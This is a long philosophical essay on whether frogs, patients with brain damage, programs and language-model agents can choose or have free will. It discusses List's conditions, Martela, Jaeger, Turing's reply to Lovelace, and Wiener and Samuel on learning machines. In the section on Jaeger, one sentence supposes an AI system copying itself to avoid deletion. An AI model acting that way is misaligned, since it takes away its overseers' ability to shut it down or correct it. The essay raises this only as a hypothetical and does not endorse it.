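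The professor's intellect wasn't entirely intact. On the card-sorting test, which Elliot found easy, he hadn't worked out the first rule after 50 attempts. The professor said he did things "just because I ought to", without any enthusiasm, and ate only on principle. For a rationalist, he is an excellent example of someone moved to act by a belief about what he ought to do. Hume might say he was acting out of habit, or on a desire too calm to notice.

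Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed a patient whose drive improved while his memory did not. LD was a 26-year-old kitchen assistant whose heart had stopped after a heroin overdose. Fifteen months later he still had very little initiative, but he scored 99, almost exactly average, on a test of reasoning with visual patterns. By 36 months, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75 percent, and he was choosing films to watch and going shopping. His reasoning score was now 92, and his memory was as poor as before. On a test where healthy people freely recall about 39 words, his score had gone from 15 to 13.

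So LD regained much of his initiative without improving at most kinds of thinking. Riveros and colleagues also cite one patient who lost initiative but could still plan and think flexibly, and another with the opposite pattern. Together, these cases are better evidence than any one of them that the brain starts actions and reasons about them in partly different ways. Riveros and colleagues acknowledge that LD's injury was diffuse, which makes it hard to tell which damage caused which problem. LD also still relied on other people for complicated plans, so his poor thinking probably limited what he could choose.

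### Choosing without thinking

Creatures that choose without thinking are much easier to find, at least if selection is enough for choosing. When a frog sees two flies, it usually snaps at one. The stronger signal in its brain may simply suppress the weaker, so we don't need to suppose that the frog compared the flies and found a reason to prefer one.

People sometimes do something similar. Loring and Meador describe two patients with frontal damage whose surroundings largely determined what they did. When their doctor murmured "museum" in an apartment, the man began studying the pictures on the walls as if he were in a gallery. The woman, who had worked as a domestic help, saw a buffet at a party and started setting out glasses and offering to serve people. Both thought they had acted naturally and of their own accord.

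None of this refutes the claim that thinking brings the ability to choose, since the claim allows that other things bring it too. But it undermines one reason for believing the claim, which is that nearly every thinker we meet can choose. Frogs can't make reasoned choices, which require reasoning by definition, but they could select long before anything could reason. Thinkers may therefore have inherited the ability to choose from ancestors that didn't think.

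### Is thinking something we do?

A Weather Watcher can't move, but perhaps it can turn its mind from the clouds in the west to the storms of last winter, and if so, it does choose something. A defender of the link between thinking and choosing can say the same about any thinker. On this view, reasoning is something people do, unlike digestion, and anyone who thinks is already choosing what to think. A juror considering her verdict, for example, concentrates on one witness, goes back to check a date, and decides when she has thought enough.

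This is the best reply to the Weather Watchers, and Strawson himself has done the most to answer it. In *Mental ballistics*, Strawson (2003) argues that hardly any of our thinking is action. Suppose a woman is stuck on a crossword clue. She can set her mind to it by rereading it, concentrating, and stopping herself from wondering what's for dinner, but then she can only wait to see whether the answer comes. She can't intend to think of "heron" in particular, because she would already have to be thinking of it to intend that.

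Seli (2017) explains in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* that Strawson counts only two kinds of mental event as actions, volition and preparing the mind to receive thoughts. For Strawson, judgments and creative ideas are not actions, because we don't intentionally control what they turn out to be. He says the same about decisions, which makes his view awkward for anyone using it to separate thinking from choosing. If he is right, the teacher's decision to resign came to her in much the same way as the crossword answer, and she was no more active in deciding than in thinking.

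Strawson's argument also seems too strict about what a person can do intentionally. Someone who opens the fridge to see what's in it doesn't intend to see half a lasagne, but she still looks on purpose. Someone who multiplies 17 by 23 in her head can't have intended to think "391", but she intended to find the product and used a method that would find it. It would be odd to say that the calculation merely happened to her. Strawson can answer that she only kept her mind on the calculation while the partial results came to her on their own. The dispute may then be about how to count actions.

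Even if some thinking is action, a defender of the link must show that all thinkers act when they think. Plenty of human reasoning doesn't seem to involve even setting one's mind to a topic. A man opens his front door, smells gas, and realises that he left the hob on. He takes the smell as evidence, so he has made an inference, but he hadn't decided to think about the hob. Thoughts of some kind may even come to people who have lost nearly all their initiative. Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013) reports that Isabelle Arnulf and colleagues woke patients with the professor's condition from REM sleep, and that some of them described dreams, although their minds were blank during the day. However, dreaming isn't reasoning, and some patients with the condition may not dream, since LD said he had started to dream again as he recovered.

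We can imagine a simpler Weather Watcher that always thinks the way the man at his front door does. When clouds appear, it concludes that rain is coming, which makes it think of mud. The weather always determines what it thinks about, and it never deliberately turns its mind to anything. This Watcher reasons, but it seems to choose nothing.

A mind that cannot choose could still settle whether it will rain or whether 391 is prime, but these aren't questions about what to do. We could call settling them choosing, just as we could say that a computer chooses which calculation to run next. Thinking would then bring choosing, but a forecaster who predicted rain would also be choosing rain.

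The simpler Watcher would probably not reason very well. Human beings working on a hard problem have to go back to doubtful steps and ignore more interesting things, and this is the part of thinking that Strawson does count as action. So a defender of the link could make the narrower claim that thinking *at length* requires choosing what to think about. That may be true of us, but it is less clear that it has to be true of every thinker. A tune can keep coming back to someone all afternoon without her deciding to return to it, and perhaps an unfinished proof could do the same in another kind of mind.

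## What separates choosing from executing a program?

Omar is going to his brother's wedding in Leeds. While he packs, the thermostat in his flat switches off the heating, and the route planner on his phone suggests the motorway. He would rather not drive, so he asks an AI agent, a language model that can search websites and buy things, to get him there by noon on Saturday for under £80. The agent finds that his usual train isn't running, compares two coaches, and books the earlier one because the later one would leave him only ten minutes to cross the city. Omar had the harder decision of whether to go at all. He and his brother quarrelled last year, and he spent most of the spring deciding.

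Most people would say that Omar chose to go, but they might hesitate to say that the agent chose the coach, because a computer only executes its program. Simon (2020) uses this objection to argue that robots can't be moral agents, since their decisions result from what somebody programmed them to do.

The usual reply is that brains follow fixed laws too. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought every cell in the body is a mindless mechanism and people are "made of mindless robots and nothing else". If following fixed laws ruled out choosing, Omar wouldn't have chosen either. This doesn't show that the agent chose anything, but it does show that executing a program isn't enough to rule out choosing. Weighing one coach against another may be part of executing a program.

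Obeying a law of nature may differ from executing a program, but that difference gives us little reason to deny that a language model can choose. A planet doesn't calculate its path from Kepler's laws, and in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that most physical processes don't compute anything and that only our simulations of them do. But the program that runs a language model consists mostly of instructions for multiplying large tables of numbers. It contains no rule about cancelled trains, just as the laws of physics contain no rule about weddings. If Omar's decision can arise from cells that individually have no concept of his brother, we need some further reason to deny that a decision can arise from multiplication.

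### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its composition and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do. For example, we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing how it works inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires, and ask what it would be sensible for it to do. Anyone who plays chess against a computer takes the intentional stance. She can't follow its circuits, but if she sees that her queen is undefended, she expects the computer to take it.

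Dennett thought that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is, by definition, an intentional system. Even a thermostat qualifies, because we can predict that it will turn on the heating by saying that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is 18.

Ned Block described a machine that poses a problem for any test based only on behaviour. Its makers have stored a sensible reply to everything that anyone could say in an hour's conversation. If Omar asked it about coaches, it would seem to weigh them as intelligently as his agent did, but it would only be looking up a stored reply. Its makers did all the weighing in advance. Nobody could build such a machine, because the list of replies would be far too long, but the example shows that two systems can behave alike when only one of them compares anything. *Interrogating artificial agency*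 concludes that we have to consider a system's architecture as well as its behaviour when we judge whether it is an agent.

### List's three conditions

The philosopher Christian List uses Dennett's method but treats its results as evidence. On his view, needing the intentional stance to explain a system is a sign that the system really is an agent but doesn't make it one, just as a driving licence is a sign that its owner can drive but doesn't give her the ability.

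List says that a being has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** There are different things it could do.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to its actions.

Someone who signs a contract in ordinary circumstances meets all three conditions, and a sleepwalker doesn't. List includes the second condition even though Dennett sometimes thought free will didn't require it. Dennett's example was Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the authorities told him to renounce his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't willing to do.

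The third condition is the most exact. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. List's example is raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He would have kept his arm down if he hadn't intended to vote "yes", and given that intention he would have raised it even from another chair. The exact state of his neurons at the time is a worse candidate for the cause, because he would have raised his arm in many other neural states too.

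The second condition, having alternatives, is harder to meet if determinism is true. List notes that almost 60 percent of professional philosophers in a recent survey called themselves compatibilists, but many compatibilists avoid the problem by dropping the requirement for alternatives. List keeps it and argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system.

Suppose that on Thursday morning Omar misses his brother, is still angry with him, and hasn't decided whether to go. Many different brain states could underlie this state of mind. If his brain is in state A, the laws of nature lead to his buying a ticket. If it is in state B, they lead to his staying at home. Omar's state of mind is therefore compatible with either action, even though his exact brain state allows only one. List says that explanations of human action work with states of mind, so what matters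 for free will is what is possible given Omar's state of mind. The same reasoning applies to a deterministic computer, whose "beliefs" and "goals" may be compatible with several exact states of its memory.

List is right that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another, but this is also true of a coin toss. Our ordinary description of a coin in the air leaves open how it will land, although its exact speed and spin may already determine the result. List can reply that the coin has no goals, so it fails his first condition. Omar's case is still a difficulty for him. If Omar's brain is in fact in state A, then he buys the ticket because of some difference between A and B that doesn't affect what he thinks or wants. The objection about luck that Kane faces seems to apply here too, at the lower level of description.

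List's own example of a predictable choice raises the opposite problem. He doesn't care for alcohol, so his friends know he will order something else in a restaurant, but he says he could order wine. If his dislike is part of his state of mind, perhaps none of the brain states that could underlie that state would lead him to order wine. To count wine as one of his options, we have to ignore the dislike and consider only what the menu and his abilities allow. Economists use "option" this way. But then "he could have ordered wine" means little more than that he would have if he had wanted to, and in that sense Danielle could have picked up the blond puppy.

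List has another argument that people have alternatives. To explain why people voted for a party, political scientists assume that the voters had several parties to choose from, compared them, and chose one. We therefore can't explain people's actions by their goals without describing them as having options. Whether they really have options depends on how seriously we should take the assumptions behind our best explanations. List takes them very seriously, and compares believing in options to believing in gravity because it explains how things fall.

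### The thermostat, the route planner, the agent and Omar

List says that we shouldn't attribute free will to a system unless we can clearly explain its behavior better by treating it as a choice-maker. A thermostat fails this test because we can easily explain its behavior without mentioning what it wants. A drop in temperature closes a switch, and the heating comes on.

List says the same about a chess computer, but this conclusion is less secure. In principle, we could describe the computer as a function from each position to the next, without mentioning goals. But there are far too many positions to write the function out as a table, so in practice we would have to say that the computer plays whichever move its program scores highest. List admits in a footnote that a critic could say this brings choice back in. *Instrumental Robots* makes a related point about AlphaGo Zero, a program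 that taught itself the board game Go. Some of its states represent the board, others specify a goal, and it makes moves that bring the board closer to that goal. On a common account of agency, that is enough to make it an agent.

A route planner probably belongs with the chess computer. It adds up the expected minutes on each road and returns the route with the smallest total. This almost fully explains why it suggested the motorway to Omar, and it would be odd to add that it wanted him to arrive early. The planner does select, because it settles on one of several routes that it represents. But it can't take account of Omar's fear of motorways unless someone converts that fear into minutes.

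Omar's agent is different, because it has no short description of this kind. To predict what it will do when the coach company's website crashes, it helps to suppose that the agent is trying to get Omar to Leeds by noon and knows of another coach company. Thinking about multiplication won't help us predict this. Sceptics reply that language models only produce statistically likely text and give different answers when a question is worded differently. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's answer that an accurate picture of the world might be very useful for predicting text, so a model trained to predict text might acquire something like beliefs. He also cites a 2023 study in which Gurnee and Tegmark found individual units in language models that reliably encoded places and dates.

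The condition about causal control can be tested. If the agent had represented the train as running, it should not have booked the coach. It should also book the coach in similar circumstances, for example if Omar writes "sort out my travel" instead of "please book my travel". If a trivial change like that would lead it to book a flight, its "belief" about the train and its "goal" of getting him there on time didn't make the difference. An agent might pass this test for some decisions and fail it for others, and List allows that free will may come in degrees.

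He isn't troubled that such agents usually wait for instructions. A hibernating animal is inactive for months, but we don't conclude that it never acts.

Omar easily passes this test on an ordinary day. We can explain why he went to the wedding by saying that he missed his brother, and no neuroscientist could give us a list of neural events that explained as much. But it is a little strange for his free will to depend on what neuroscientists can do. In a draft of the same paper, List (2024) asked whether it was "explanatorily indispensable" to see a system as a choice-maker, while in the final version he asks only for good explanatory reasons to do so. If engineers learned to trace every booking through the agent's network, the language of goals would become less indispensable to them, but the agent would not have changed. List can say that the engineers lost some evidence that the agent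 is a choice-maker, but that it still is one. He would then have to say more about what being a choice-maker is.

### Martela's killer drone

List wants to explain what artificial free will would be, and doesn't claim that any current system has it. In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychologist at Aalto University in Finland, applies List's conditions to two agents built on language models and concludes that both meet them and so have free will.

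One of Martela's examples is Voyager, which plays Minecraft, a computer game about digging up materials and making things from them. In systems of this kind, according to *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, the language model breaks a large objective into smaller tasks, attempts them, evaluates how it did, and revises its plan. Voyager also experiments and keeps a library of the skills it has acquired. Martela's other example, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, is Spitenik, a fictional killer drone which he imagines with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. He argues that we have to assume such agents have free will to understand and predict what they do.

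The drone can't add much evidence because Martela made up its behaviour. It mainly shows what would follow if a real drone behaved that way. Voyager is a better case. If it has a stone pickaxe and starts digging down, its search for iron explains why, and we can see that it might have gone hunting instead. This supports crediting Voyager with a goal and some beliefs. Whether it also supports crediting Voyager with free will depends on List's argument that such explanations assume real options, and on what counts as a real option.

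Martela says these agents have *functional* free will, which he distinguishes from physical free will. He defends this approach by arguing that we can never observe anything "from the inside", so we have to rely on what we need to assume from the outside. He therefore leaves open whether Voyager's physical state allowed only one move and whether Voyager experiences anything. List dislikes the label because it makes functional free will sound like a lesser kind. He thinks there is only one kind of free will, which exists only at the level of agents.

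Functional free will also leaves out much of what people want from free will when they hold each other responsible. Martela says free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. He told ZME Science that if a dog attacks a child, we blame the dog and try to train it, but this doesn't excuse the owner, and AI developers are in the owner's position. We tell a dog off to change what it does next, but most people wouldn't think the dog deserved it in the way that a guest who knowingly ate the last of the cake might.

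*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, warns that developers will use this kind of theory to claim that the system made the decision and they didn't. I think Martela's dog example answers this well enough. An owner who says "the dog decided" may be telling the truth but still has to pay the hospital bill.

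### Must a chooser be alive?

Jaeger thinks people misuse the word "agent" when they apply it to AI. A living cell makes its own parts. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats, some of which form a membrane. The membrane controls what enters and leaves, which keeps conditions inside the cell suitable for metabolism. These processes depend on each other and together keep the cell in existence. Jaeger calls this self-manufacture *autopoiesis*, and argues that it gives every organism its own goal of staying alive. A bacterium swimming towards food is acting on its own behalf, whereas a program works towards an objective that came from a person.

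The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell traces agency to the efforts of living things to keep themselves alive. List quotes Farnsworth as saying that the main impediment to free will in present-day robots is that they aren't "Kantian wholes". The parts of a Kantian whole exist for and by means of one another, as Kant thought the parts of an organism do.

Jaeger concedes that computers can simulate self-producing systems, as people have known since John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing automata. But he thinks such a simulation would probably always be incomplete, and that software is too separate from the machine it runs on. The same program can run on many computers, whereas a cell's genes make the very enzymes that read them. So copying itself to avoid deletion would not make an AI system self-producing in his sense.

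Jaeger describes a real difference, since a bacterium has a stake in finding food that Omar's agent doesn't have in finding a coach. But it is hard to derive a condition for choosing from this difference. Being alive is not enough for choosing, because the bacterium meets Jaeger's standard and makes no reasoned choices. Jaeger himself says that his kind of agency needs no cognition or intention.

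Self-maintenance doesn't seem necessary for choosing either. Imagine that surgeons gradually replace Omar's cells with durable parts that do the same work but never rebuild themselves, and that a technician services him once a year. He still misses his brother, weighs this against the quarrel, and buys a ticket. If he chose before the operations, it would be strange if he stopped choosing because a technician now maintains him. Jaeger would doubt that such parts could do the same work, and he may be right about the engineering. He could also say that Omar's goals are still his own because Omar acquired them while he was alive. But then choosing would depend on where the goals came from, and Omar would no longer have to maintain himself to choose.

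Acting on someone else's behalf doesn't rule out choosing. A solicitor pursuing her client's aims still chooses which witnesses to call, even if she privately hopes he loses. Like programs, organisms don't choose their first goal. Anselm thought even an angel has to start from an inclination it didn't give itself. It may still matter where the goal came from, particularly if a designer supplied it on purpose.

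Jaeger also argues that organisms live in a "large world" of vague and ambiguous problems, while algorithms can handle only well-defined ones. This argument has become less convincing since he made it in 2023, because people now give agents vague instructions every day. "Get me to my brother's wedding," for example, doesn't specify how much walking Omar will put up with or whether he minds arriving with creased trousers.

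### Things that are up to an agent

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Maud van Lier proposes a test for agency that doesn't require life. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define an agent as roughly anything that produces an effect on its surroundings. Van Lier objects that this would make an earthquake an agent, and prefers the philosopher Helen Steward's idea that agents are entities that things can be *up to*. For example, a hungry animal has to eat eventually, but it is up to the animal when to eat, which way to go, and how to pick up the food.

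One of van Lier's examples is a self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system designs chemistry experiments and a robot carries them out. The system seems autonomous because it generates hypotheses, which used to be the researcher's job. But it often generates them by a method that somebody set in advance, and it can run only the experiments its robot arm allows, so we might equally call it very advanced automation.

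Van Lier borrows the phrase "indeterminate determinability" from Edmund Husserl to distinguish autonomous behaviour from automated behaviour. An agent has a recognisable style, which depends on what kind of thing it is, its history and its environment, but it can always depart from that style. For example, Omar is usually late and his friends expect it, but he could still arrive on time. Van Lier thinks one can argue either way about whether language models fit this description. Their behaviour has stable patterns and some randomness, and their training might count as a history. But it isn't clear that a model can decline to respond, or that it can decide anything without a prompt.

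It is hard to say what kind of departure from a style would count as choosing. Suppose an engineer adds a random device to Omar's thermostat, so that about once a week it turns on the heating when it should turn it off. The thermostat now sometimes departs from its style, but what it does is still not up to it. The randomness in a language model is not much better evidence of choice. When a model writes, it usually draws each word at random from a range of likely ones, and its operators can turn the randomness down until it nearly always picks the most likely word. It would be surprising if an agent stopped being an agent because someone changed that setting.

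Choosers don't need to be unpredictable, either. A scrupulously honest shopkeeper gives the right change every time, and we don't think less of her choice because we could have predicted it. Van Lier would say that she *could* depart from her style, and that she ultimately settles what she does. Perhaps so, but that doesn't explain how settling something differs from having it merely happen in her, and neither does randomness. Van Lier's question about declining to respond may be more useful. Language models refuse some requests, so we can ask whether a refusal depends on what the model represents about the request or only on a forbidden word.

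### Must a chooser be conscious?

Nahmias, Allen and Loveall point out in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* that philosophers who agree on little else about free will tend to assume it requires consciousness, but that few have explained why.

"Consciousness" can mean two things. Information is access-conscious when a system can use it widely, in reasoning, deliberating and reporting. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as how it feels to be in pain. Omar's agent may have something close to access consciousness, since it used the fact about the train to search for coaches, compare them, and explain the booking to Omar. If free will needs only access consciousness, the agent's lack of feelings wouldn't count against its having free will.

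Nahmias and colleagues favour an explanation based on feelings. It draws on Peter Strawson, who connected responsibility with emotions such as resentment, gratitude and guilt, and on Frankfurt's later view that free agents are guided by what they care about. Omar and his brother will both feel terrible if Omar misses the wedding. If the agent books the wrong coach, it may apologise, but perhaps nothing has gone badly for it.

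List denies that free will requires experience. He appeals to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. Omar's zombie twin would also compare reasons for and against going to the wedding, and would have stayed at home if the comparison had come out differently. Someone who thinks nothing can count as a reason for a zombie would reject this description. Dennett thought zombies were impossible.

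Companies may be a better counterexample because they exist. A company's board can compare the costs of two factories and close one, and social scientists explain such decisions by treating the company as an agent with aims. Hardly anyone thinks the company feels anything. But its directors do, so the example doesn't show that choice is possible where nobody is conscious.

Consciousness alone is not enough for choosing. The imaginary Weather Watchers have vivid hopes about sunshine but can't do anything about them. If consciousness matters to choosing, it must be because of what it adds to a being that can already act.

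The Tehran critique says that List's conditions describe only "functional autonomy", in which a system pursues fixed ends in flexible ways. It argues that "strong free will" also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, which takes feeling because nobody can care about a value without it. On this view, no current AI system has strong free will.

The condition is reasonable, but it may be too demanding. A mother who has never questioned whether she should protect her children can still choose a school for them. Strawson's regress is also a problem. If Omar revises an ultimate goal because of his values, those values were already guiding him, so the goal may not have been ultimate. Even if *human* caring always involves feeling, we would need an argument that nothing else could play the same role. A system could have standing priorities that shaped its other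 goals and that it worked to preserve. Whether that would be caring is close to the question we started with.

### What most people think

In a 2015 study described by Nahmias and colleagues, Joshua Shepherd tested whether people who aren't philosophers connect free will with consciousness. Participants read about robots that look, talk and act like humans. Some read that the robots feel pain, have emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate, while others read that they do none of these things. A robot called Sal then finds a wallet and, depending on the version, keeps it or returns it. In both cases, participants tended to say that Sal was free and responsible if they thought he was conscious, and to deny it if they thought he wasn't.

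The two descriptions differ in more than feeling, though. Participants who read about the unconscious Sal also learned that he doesn't consciously deliberate. They may have denied him free will because they thought he hadn't weighed what to do with the wallet, an explanation List could accept.

Nahmias and colleagues followed up Shepherd's work to find out which features of consciousness matter to people. Conscious Entities' *Feeling free* (2019) reports that people were again more willing to attribute free will to robots that were conscious, and that they gave most weight to subjective experience, especially emotion. This emphasis on feeling is harder for List to accommodate, because a robot could deliberate very well without feeling anything.

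These robots were imaginary, and people may respond differently to machines they have used. According to List, research by Astobiza (2024) suggests that the public broadly does not believe machines have minds or free will. But opinions may be changing. Shevlin (2025) writes in *Behaviourism's Revenge* that users increasingly attribute mental states to AI systems, sometimes playfully and sometimes sincerely.

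Surveys can show what people mean by "free will", which matters to List because he wants his definition to match common sense. If most people think that a chooser must be able to feel, his definition matches common sense less well than he hopes. But surveys can't show that people are right about any particular machine. Someone who knows nothing about how an agent works may decide whether it has free will based on how politely it apologises or the fact that it runs on a server.

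### Which kind of choosing?

These criteria disagree partly because they concern different kinds of choosing. The intentional stance, used as generously as Dennett sometimes used it, captures selection. It counts both a thermostat and Block's machine, which looks up every response, as choosing in this sense.

List's conditions come closest to reasoned choice. A being that meets them acts on its beliefs and goals, and would have acted differently if these had been different. The conditions are a little looser than reasoned choice because List allows options to be evaluated quickly and instinctively, so an animal might meet them without assessing any reasons. They don't require reflective choice. Omar's agent could meet them without ever asking whether getting people to weddings is worth doing, and Frankfurt's wanton could meet them when he compares dealers.

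Van Lier's test, as Steward states it, is mostly about selection. An animal that settles which path to take to the water may have no reason to prefer either. The test also requires the outcome to be up to the animal, which could be true of any of the stronger kinds of choosing as well.

The requirement that a chooser be able to revise its goals in light of its values describes reflective choice. The requirement that it be conscious concerns whether the choice matters to the chooser. It doesn't describe any of the four kinds of choice, since a being could feel a great deal without selecting anything.

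Jaeger's criterion doesn't match any of them either. Even if a bacterium's goals are its own, it at most selects. But when he complains that a program's objectives always come from outside, he seems to be asking for ultimate authorship, which a bacterium also lacks because it never chose to want to stay alive.

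## Can a machine go beyond what its makers put into it?

Jaeger's complaint that a program's objectives always come from a person has a famous precedent. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. To discourage exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

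Lovelace pointed out that the engine could solve a formula that nobody had ever worked out, provided somebody knew which operations to carry out. She also thought it would eliminate mistakes in arithmetic like astronomers' calculations of disturbances in the Moon's motion. They had calculated about 295 numbers, but their results agreed exactly in only 101 cases, and in fourteen others they disagreed about whether the number was positive or negative. Lovelace explained, card by card, how the engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many parts of mathematics. Twenty-five operation cards would be enough however far the calculation went, so the engine could have produced numbers that nobody had ever seen, but a person had to work out what to put on the cards.

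### Turing's replies

A century later, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He observed that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, meaning it could imitate any other digital machine if it had enough memory and speed. So if any digital machine can originate something, the engine could have too, with the right program. Lovelace therefore couldn't rule out a machine that originates something just by studying Babbage's designs, though Turing's argument leaves open whether such a machine is possible.

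Turing answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by asking how anybody could be certain that his own original work hadn't grown from a seed that his teachers planted. People can owe something to others and still be original. A composer who writes a fine symphony, for example, has usually listened to a great many others.

Turing rejected the claim that a machine can never surprise us. He said that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had done his own calculations in a hurry. He expected critics to reply that the surprise came from his own creativity and was no credit to the machine, but he pointed out that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much creativity. He thought the claim came from assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. But someone can know how to multiply for forty years without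 noticing that 391 is 17 times 23.

### Wiener and Samuel

In 1960 two Americans had a similar argument in the journal *Science*. One was Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in.

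Wiener's main example was checkers. A simple program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move, then plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews its past games, finds which weights are most closely associated with winning, and uses those from then on. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours, such a program could clearly beat the person who had programmed it. He thought that it showed originality in both its weights and its tactics, and that its maker no longer had fully effective control over it.

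Wiener worried that a fast machine might finish a job before anybody understood how it was doing it. He compared the owner of an intelligent machine to a Roman with a Greek philosopher for a slave. The Roman wants his slave to be clever enough to help him and also to obey him completely, and Wiener thought nobody could have both.

Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM, answered four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of his reply. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, except when it malfunctions, only what people put into it comes out. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.

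It is odd that Samuel said this, because he had written a checkers program that learned. In the abstract of his paper on it, he says a computer can learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than the person who wrote its program. He gave the computer the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. He did not specify how much each feature mattered, or even whether it was good or bad to have.

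Wiener and Samuel largely agreed about the facts. As Wiener said, nobody had put the winning weights into the program, but Samuel was right that he had given it the aim of winning. The program could find new ways to win, but it could not have chosen to let a child win out of kindness.

Samuel added that anyone who disagreed with him had to believe in magic, or else believe that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. A compatibilist can avoid both by saying that people's actions are mechanical but people still have wills, because having a will depends on how the mechanism works. Samuel would have needed a further argument that no machine could work that way. He doesn't seem to have changed his mind. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised an earlier paper of Wiener's as level-headed and gave the *Science*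 article as an example of the later ones that weren't.

### From writing rules to training

Suppose a company wants an app that warns people like Nadia before they send a cruel message. A programmer could write rules for it, such as a list of insults. She would know exactly why the app flagged a message, but the app would miss "I suppose you did your best" unless she had thought to include it.

Or she could train a neural network, which is a very large formula containing adjustable numbers called weights. She starts with random weights, feeds in thousands of messages that people have labelled as cruel or harmless, and measures how wrong the network's answers are. For each weight she then calculates a slope, which is how quickly the error would grow if that weight went up slightly, and she moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

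new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

After many repetitions, the network can recognise cruel messages, including some kinds she never thought of. She chose the examples, the formula and the step size, but she never wrote down what makes a message cruel, and she may not be able to find it by looking at the weights.

Companies make language models in much the same way, on a far larger scale. They adjust billions of weights until the model is good at predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, then adjust them further to favour the kinds of answer they want. Samuel chose which features of a checkers position his program would consider and left it to find the weights, whereas training now usually finds the features as well.

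In 1950, Turing proposed programming something like a child's mind and educating it, rather than programming an adult mind. He predicted that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and thought this made it strange to insist that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

### Can a program break its own rules?

None of this lets a model break the rules of its own computation. Arithmetic on its weights, its input and any random numbers it draws determines every word it writes. If a chip fails and the arithmetic goes wrong, engineers treat this as a fault, not as a free choice by the model. So no machine goes "beyond the program" if that means doing something that the program and its input don't allow.

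A machine does only what its program makes it do, but this is less of a limitation than it sounds. Turing distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct, such as "Stop at red lights", is something a person can know about and act on. A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to a person's body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. A driver who goes through a red light breaks a rule of conduct without breaking any law of nature. Similarly, if developers train a model to be polite and it insults a customer, it has broken their rule even though all of its multiplications were correct. If we say that the model only did what its program made it do, we can also say that the driver only did what his brain made him do.

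The same distinction explains how a program can follow fixed rules and still learn. The rule for adjusting the weights stays the same during training, but the network's response to "I suppose you did your best" may change completely. Turing suggested a parallel with the US Constitution, presumably because Congress can change a law without changing how it makes laws.

When people say that a machine has gone beyond its program, they may mean that it produced an output nobody predicted, found a result its makers didn't know, pursued an aim they didn't intend, or revised its own aims. They don't usually mean that it broke the rules of its computation. Each of the four claims needs different evidence.

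### Outputs that nobody predicted

It is easy to write a program whose output nobody can predict. Turing wrote one for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one.

Anybody with a copy of the program, a pencil and enough patience could have predicted the computer's replies perfectly. Turing's challengers couldn't predict them because they hadn't seen the program, so their inability gives us no reason to think that the computer chose its replies.

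### Results that the makers did not know

In November 2026, OpenAI published a proof by one of its models that settled a famous question about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ steps. Over several decades, mathematicians found methods that reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the resulting grid alone contains *n*² numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described an exponent of 2 as mathematicians' goal, and Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, says many researchers expected it to be the answer.

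The exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI published methods in October that come as close to 9/4 as anyone likes, and that the November paper shows no method can do better. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), multiplying two *n* by *n* grids of numbers takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For two 10,000 by 10,000 grids, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion multiplications for the textbook method. Kasanmascheff reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the number 9/4 than by the prospect of anyone proving that the exponent is more than 2.

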